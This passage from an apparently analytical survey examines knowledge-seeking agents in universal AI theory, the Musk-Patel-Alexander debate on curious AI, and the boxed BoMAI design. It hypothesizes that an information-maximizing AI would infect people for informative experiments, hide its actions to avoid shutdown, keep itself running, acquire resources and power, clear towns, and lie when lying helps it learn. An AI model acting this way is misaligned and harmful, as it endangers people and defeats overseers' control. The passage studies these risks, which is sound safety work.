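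Their concern still applies to a knowledge-seeker with a shorter list of candidates that it can edit. An agent with two equally likely candidates, H₁ and H₂, would gain 1 bit by deleting H₂ or by declaring itself certain of H₁. It could gain much more by inventing candidates. Suppose it adds one that predicts a flash at the next step and gives it a weight of 1/2, leaving 1/4 each for H₁ and H₂. This raises the entropy of its beliefs from 1 bit to 1.5. When no flash comes, the agent eliminates the new candidate and scores 0.5 bits. If adding candidates carries no penalty, it can repeat this forever.

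The penalty that stops the forgetting loop also stops this, because it subtracts the same 0.5 bits from the agent's score when the agent adds the candidate. But it gives the agent no reason to add a true hypothesis. In the earlier case where A returns 1 half the time, H₁ and H₂ are both false. When the agent is almost certain of H₁, its predictions have an average loss of 1.74 bits per trial. Adding a fair-coin hypothesis could reduce this to 1 bit, but the entropy score counts the addition as a loss of knowledge.

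A sealed test of predictions, like the one Mittal and Gupta describe, would reward adding the fair-coin hypothesis once the agent's predictions improved. An agent that gives the fair coin zero weight might still refuse to add it, because its present beliefs imply that the hypothesis will never improve anything. Judging by present beliefs protects an agent from self-deception, but it can also preserve a mistake the agent cannot recognize.

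### Agents that their world computes

Goals, memories and lists of hypotheses are all physical states of a machine. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the 2012 paper in which Orseau and Ring let the environment compute the agent, therefore drops the separate treatment of each part. The agent begins as a block of bits in the world's memory. If s is the next state of that block, the value of its past states is

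V(past) = Σ ρ(s | past) · [ γ · u(past, s) + V(past, s) ], summed over all states s

In this formula, the world's rules determine what the block does next, so unlike the earlier planning formulas, it includes no choice of action. The programmer makes the only choice by selecting the initial bits, up to some maximum length, that give the highest value.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", persists. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it, so the best initial arrangement of cells might need to detect and avoid them. The utility function does not have to be stored in the agent, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon disappear.

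This makes knowledge hard to specify as a goal. The beliefs in the formula belong to ρ, the designer's model of the world, and the block itself may have none. If the utility rewards improbable states, a block scrambled by physical noise scores well. If it rewards information about the world as measured by ρ, a passive recording device could score as well as a machine that understands what it records. A designer who wanted an agent that knows things would have to define which physical states count as its beliefs.

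In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau replied to critics who found the framework too general. He agreed that it can describe a stone, but pointed out that a real machine might copy itself or spread across many computers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their doubt seems justified for knowledge-seeking, since the formula doesn't define what it would mean for the agent to know something.

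*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, including that its model of the world must fit inside that world. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* separates the problem of inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent from the problem of achieving goals in it. An embedded knowledge-seeker would need to solve the inference problem just to define its utility.

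Wyeth and Hutter analyze "joint AIXI", which uses one universal distribution to predict both its percepts and its own actions. They show that if an adversary selects the actions, its predictions can fail even in an environment that only repeats each action back as a percept. Normalizing the distribution fixes this for deterministic environments, but whether it does so for noisy ones is an open question. It is also unknown whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure.

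Joint AIXI seeks reward, but the result about its predictions would matter to any agent with the same beliefs. A knowledge-seeker with those beliefs could also raise its score just by choosing certain actions. Suppose it gives equal weight to two universes that differ only in the probability that it takes action 1, which is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. By taking action 1, it would gain 0.531 bits before any percept arrived, and by repeating the action it could become almost certain that it was in the first universe, only because of its own choices. Its designer could prevent this by scoring only the change in belief that follows each percept.

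Much of the recent work on self-prediction is about reward alone. Self-AIXI predicts its own policy and uses that prediction in place of a full search over plans. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives Self-AIXI a sound basis using reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents, which can lead two identical copies to cooperate where classical game theory predicts they will betray each other. Neither paper shows what a self-predicting agent would do if it wanted only information.

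Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) connect Self-AIXI with curiosity in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They add a term that draws the agent's model of its own behavior toward the optimal policy, and interpret it as a form of empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. But empowerment measures control, and an agent can have control with nothing left to learn. For example, a panel of eight buttons that each light a different lamp offers 3 bits of empowerment at every press, but KL-KSA gets no value from it after learning which button lights which lamp.

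*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives an embedded agent a drive called interactivity, based on how its past inputs relate to its future outputs, and states that the aim is not an accurate model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper on missing probability does cover knowledge-seeking, because it extends AIXI to a general class of utility functions that includes Orseau's. However, its agent computes outside the environment.

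## What an agent that wants only knowledge would do with the world

Ring and Orseau concluded in their 2011 paper on the delusion box that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited to implement an Artificial General Intelligence", a machine that can learn almost any task. Of the four agents they compared, it was the only one that behaved as designed, because it did not use the box to cheat.

This is a reason to expect that the agent will pursue knowledge of the real world, but it leaves open whether anyone else should want it to. A machine can work as designed and still do harm, as one designed to dig up a city would.

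Orseau presented the agent's independence from a teacher as an advantage over AIXI, but it also removes a means of control. A teacher can withhold reward when AIXI does harm, at least until AIXI takes control of the reward. Nobody can do this to KL-KSA, because people don't set any part of its utility. People can influence its choices only by changing what it expects to learn.

### People as sources of evidence

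KL-KSA's utility depends only on its beliefs about the environment. If two plans would change those beliefs equally, they have the same value, whatever else they do to the world.

Suppose the agent wants to know which of two equally likely hypotheses explains how a disease spreads. It can observe people who catch the disease by chance, or deliberately infect people under controlled conditions. The controlled experiment yields 0.531 bits, the same as action A in the earlier example, while observation is less reliable and yields only 0.173 bits. The agent chooses to infect people, and their suffering does not lower its score.

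Harm to others matters to the agent only when it reduces what the agent can learn. For example, the subjects might die before the agent had learned all it could from them, or other people might shut down the laboratory. An agent that relied on people to run its instruments would therefore have a reason to treat them well, or to hide what it was doing, for as long as it needed them.

Resources help the agent because they give it more experiments to choose from. An extra option cannot lower the value of its best plan if having it changes nothing else, because the agent can ignore it. If a power station would let the agent run a more informative experiment, it has a reason to acquire one. It also has a reason to keep running, as long as it expects to learn more that way.

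*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that self-preservation, power-seeking and self-improvement would help an AI with almost any goal, and the argument also applies to an agent that wants only knowledge. These behaviors could bring an AI into conflict with people, who might threaten its existence or its access to resources, even if its explicit goal had nothing to do with people.

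The agent loses interest in a subject as it learns more about it, but it can still do harm. It would use up a whole continent to gain a thousandth of a bit of information if no other plan offered more.

### The case that curiosity protects humanity

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would lead a powerful AI to protect people. In July 2023, shortly after he announced his AI company xAI, Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI was probably the safest kind. He thought a superintelligence would find a world with humanity much more interesting than one without it, and that humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

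Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and an AI with that mission has to exist to understand anything, so Musk expects it to want intelligence to last and spread. He also expects it to want to see how humanity develops. He argued that eliminating people would provide the materials for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would destroy the information associated with humanity. He described these predictions as probable, not certain, and said he did not expect people to control such an AI.

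Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees expand their territory. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have created protected areas for them instead. Those protected areas support his case only if curiosity alone would have led humans to create them. Many people who protect chimpanzees also care about them, whereas KL-KSA would not care about them.

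Musk also argued that an AI cannot understand the universe if it is deluded, which resembles Ring and Orseau's reason for recommending a knowledge-seeker. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. An AI could likewise be rigorous about physics and still be dangerous if given power.

Scott Alexander replied to the 2023 version of the argument in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might study human flourishing until it had learned enough and then turn to something else, or dissect a few thousand people and replace the rest with simulations that use few resources. Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders,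 because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected to the comparison with rocks because an AI that maximizes something compares humanity with everything else it could do with the same resources. If identical robots were uninteresting, for example, it could build varied ones. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues similarly that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

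### What remains to be learned

The dispute is hard to settle while "interesting" has no definition. For KL-KSA it has one, and some of the objections then fail.

Mowshowitz suggests that for an agent that wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer is "nowhere". Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and that destroys the solar system because it can be certain about empty space. Both describe an agent that wants to be certain about what it will find, much like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker.

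KL-KSA values learning. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses that predict different futures for a city. Watching the city develop would give it 1 bit of information. Destroying the city would make the future certain but give it no information, because both hypotheses predict the same ruins. Alexander also worries that a curious AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex. The Square and Shannon agents pose that danger, but KL-KSA does not value noise it recognizes as noise.

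KL-KSA therefore has a reason to preserve people it has not finished studying. Musk's argument is sound on this point, but the reason does not last.

Suppose the agent could learn 1,000 more bits from the people of a town, and at each step it learns a tenth of what remains. It could instead clear the town to make room for an instrument that would supply 1 bit per step for a very long time. The town supplies 100 bits at the first step, so the agent leaves it alone. After 44 steps, the town supplies less than 1 bit per step, and the agent clears it.

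Musk's point that eliminating people gains very little means that the instrument is worth much less than this. But even if the instrument supplies only a thousandth of a bit per step, the agent still clears the town after 110 steps. The town would last longer if the agent learned about it more slowly, or if the instrument ran out of things to reveal first. The agent values the town only for the information it still offers.

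KL-KSA does not value novelty as such. Once it understands people as well as its observations allow, it treats any remaining unpredictability in their behavior as noise. Much of the future history that Musk expects a curious AI to enjoy could therefore be worthless to it, even though people keep doing new things. It could value a rock with an unknown interior more than a person whose behavior it already understands.

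The agent also has no reason to preserve people if it can get the same information another way. A detailed scan that answered all its remaining questions about a person would be worth as much as a lifetime of observing them, and more under discounting because the information would arrive sooner.

### Curiosity and power

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an agent can seek power for its own sake as well as to secure future reward. They attribute this to empowerment, or control over what happens next, which they treat as a form of curiosity. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions that give the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that considers only that reward may be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions. They warn that an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity could also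 seek power.

The mathematics supports a narrower claim. Their central equation can be written as

variational empowerment = I − Σ KL(π*, ζ)

I is ordinary empowerment, π* is the optimal policy, and ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behavior. The sum covers the next k steps and is averaged over possible histories. Earlier work on Self-AIXI, a reward-seeker that predicts its own actions, showed that its performance approaches AIXI's under suitable conditions. Hayashi and Takahashi assume that the divergence between π* and ζ also approaches zero, and conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment.

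But a smaller divergence brings variational empowerment closer to I without making I larger. Suppose an agent starts beside the earlier panel of eight buttons, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment, and the only reward is in a cell where just one action is possible. The optimal policy is to enter the cell and stay there. An agent that learns this policy perfectly reduces the divergence to zero, but its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.

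The paper is also inconsistent about the weight of the divergence term, which is positive in the main text and negative in part of the appendix. With a positive weight, the rule for choosing actions penalizes those that the optimal policy favors more than the agent's prediction does.

Hayashi and Takahashi call their results mainly conceptual and assume unlimited computation. The agents they analyze seek reward, so the paper does not prove that a pure knowledge-seeker would seek power. The simpler argument about resources gives a better reason to expect such behavior, but only where power would help the agent learn.

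*MISR* (2024), a set of tests for AI agents based on language models, also describes knowledge-seeking as a possible component of power-seeking. In one test, the agent has to search a Linux system for the answers to several questions. In another, it explores the system freely. The hardest versions give it no additional information about the system in advance. These tests measure how well an agent can gather information when someone asks it to, but not whether it wants information for its own sake.

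### Using information gain to call for a human

Information gain can also be useful in an agent that does not have it as a goal. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) use it to decide when a person should take over from their reward-seeking agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It works in episodes and maximizes only the reward in the current one. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

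At the start of each episode, BoMAI calculates IG, the information it would expect to gain if a human mentor chose every action in that episode. This includes information about the mentor's policy as well as about the world. The mentor takes over with probability

p = min{ 1, η · IG }

where η is a constant. Otherwise, BoMAI chooses the actions that would earn the most reward according to its most probable model of the world. The Mentee agent described earlier also defers to a mentor in this way, but without the sealed room.

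Cohen and colleagues prove that p tends to zero. BoMAI expects to gain at least p · IG bits from each episode, and because p is never more than η · IG, this is at least p²/η bits. The total it expects to gain cannot exceed the entropy of its starting beliefs, which must be finite. BoMAI therefore expects the sum of p² over all episodes to be at most η times that entropy.

With η = 0.1 per bit and an entropy of 100 bits, the sum is at most 10. BoMAI then expects at most 1,000 episodes in which the mentor has at least a 10 percent chance of taking over. The limit in the true environment may be larger by a constant factor. In the long run, BoMAI earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

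KL-KSA chooses its experiments by information gain, so it can choose a harmful experiment because it is informative. BoMAI uses information gain only to set the probability that a person will choose instead, and that person can reject any experiment, however informative. In a forum discussion, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen added that human "parents" might guide an agent toward situations where learning and safety conflict less.

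The argument that BoMAI will not seek outside power depends on a locked door and on BoMAI learning that events outside the room cannot affect the reward it maximizes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, derive the second condition from a prior that accounts for how much information a model has to store and from an assumption that they investigate empirically. They also describe BoMAI as "not remotely tractable", because it has to consider a huge number of models, including one of the whole world.

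### Learners with limited computation

An ideal knowledge-seeker has no use for a computer, because it already knows what every program would output. It needs instruments to find out which program describes its environment. A real machine, by contrast, has to run a program to learn its output.

A knowledge-seeker with limited computation can give itself new knowledge, so Orseau's point in the interview with Muehlhauser that an agent cannot do this does not apply to it. Such an agent would therefore want processors and electricity as well as telescopes, and its demand for them might never end.

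Suppose a 200-bit program prints an endless series of digits, each taking longer to calculate than the one before. The ideal agent can learn at most about 200 bits from the series, because that is enough to identify the program. A limited agent that treats each digit as a new fact, with all ten possibilities equally likely, scores 3.3 bits every time. Its total passes 200 bits after 61 digits and can keep growing as long as the agent has the resources. The proof that an ideal agent's curiosity can be satisfied does not cover this limited agent.

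Limited computation could be good or bad for people. An agent that cannot work out what people will do has a reason to keep watching them, and leaving them alone might be the way to find out that takes the fewest resources. Alexander expects crude simulations to take fewer. The outcome depends on how many resources computation takes and how much detail the agent wants, neither of which appears in the ideal model.

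Developers also have no reliable way to give a system KL-KSA's goal. Alexander points out that training rewards behavior that looks curious, which many different goals could produce. An AI that explored ruins in Guatemala and moons of Neptune might be curious only about things that already exist. It might later prevent people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated and it was not curious about what they would do. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that instilling maximal curiosity would be essentially as hard as instilling human values.

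xAI's chatbot Grok gives some recent evidence. In 2025, its instructions told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. If Anyone Builds It recounts that Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. This is weak evidence about how a true knowledge-seeker would behave, since an instruction about what to say does not give a system a desire to learn. It is better evidence of how hard it is to turn an intention to build a truth-seeking AI into a system that seeks the truth.

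In the interview with Patel, Musk proposed training AI against reality, because a rocket design that gets the physics wrong will fail. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. KL-KSA could do the same. It seeks accurate beliefs for itself but has no reason to share them, and it would lie to people whenever it expected to learn more by lying.
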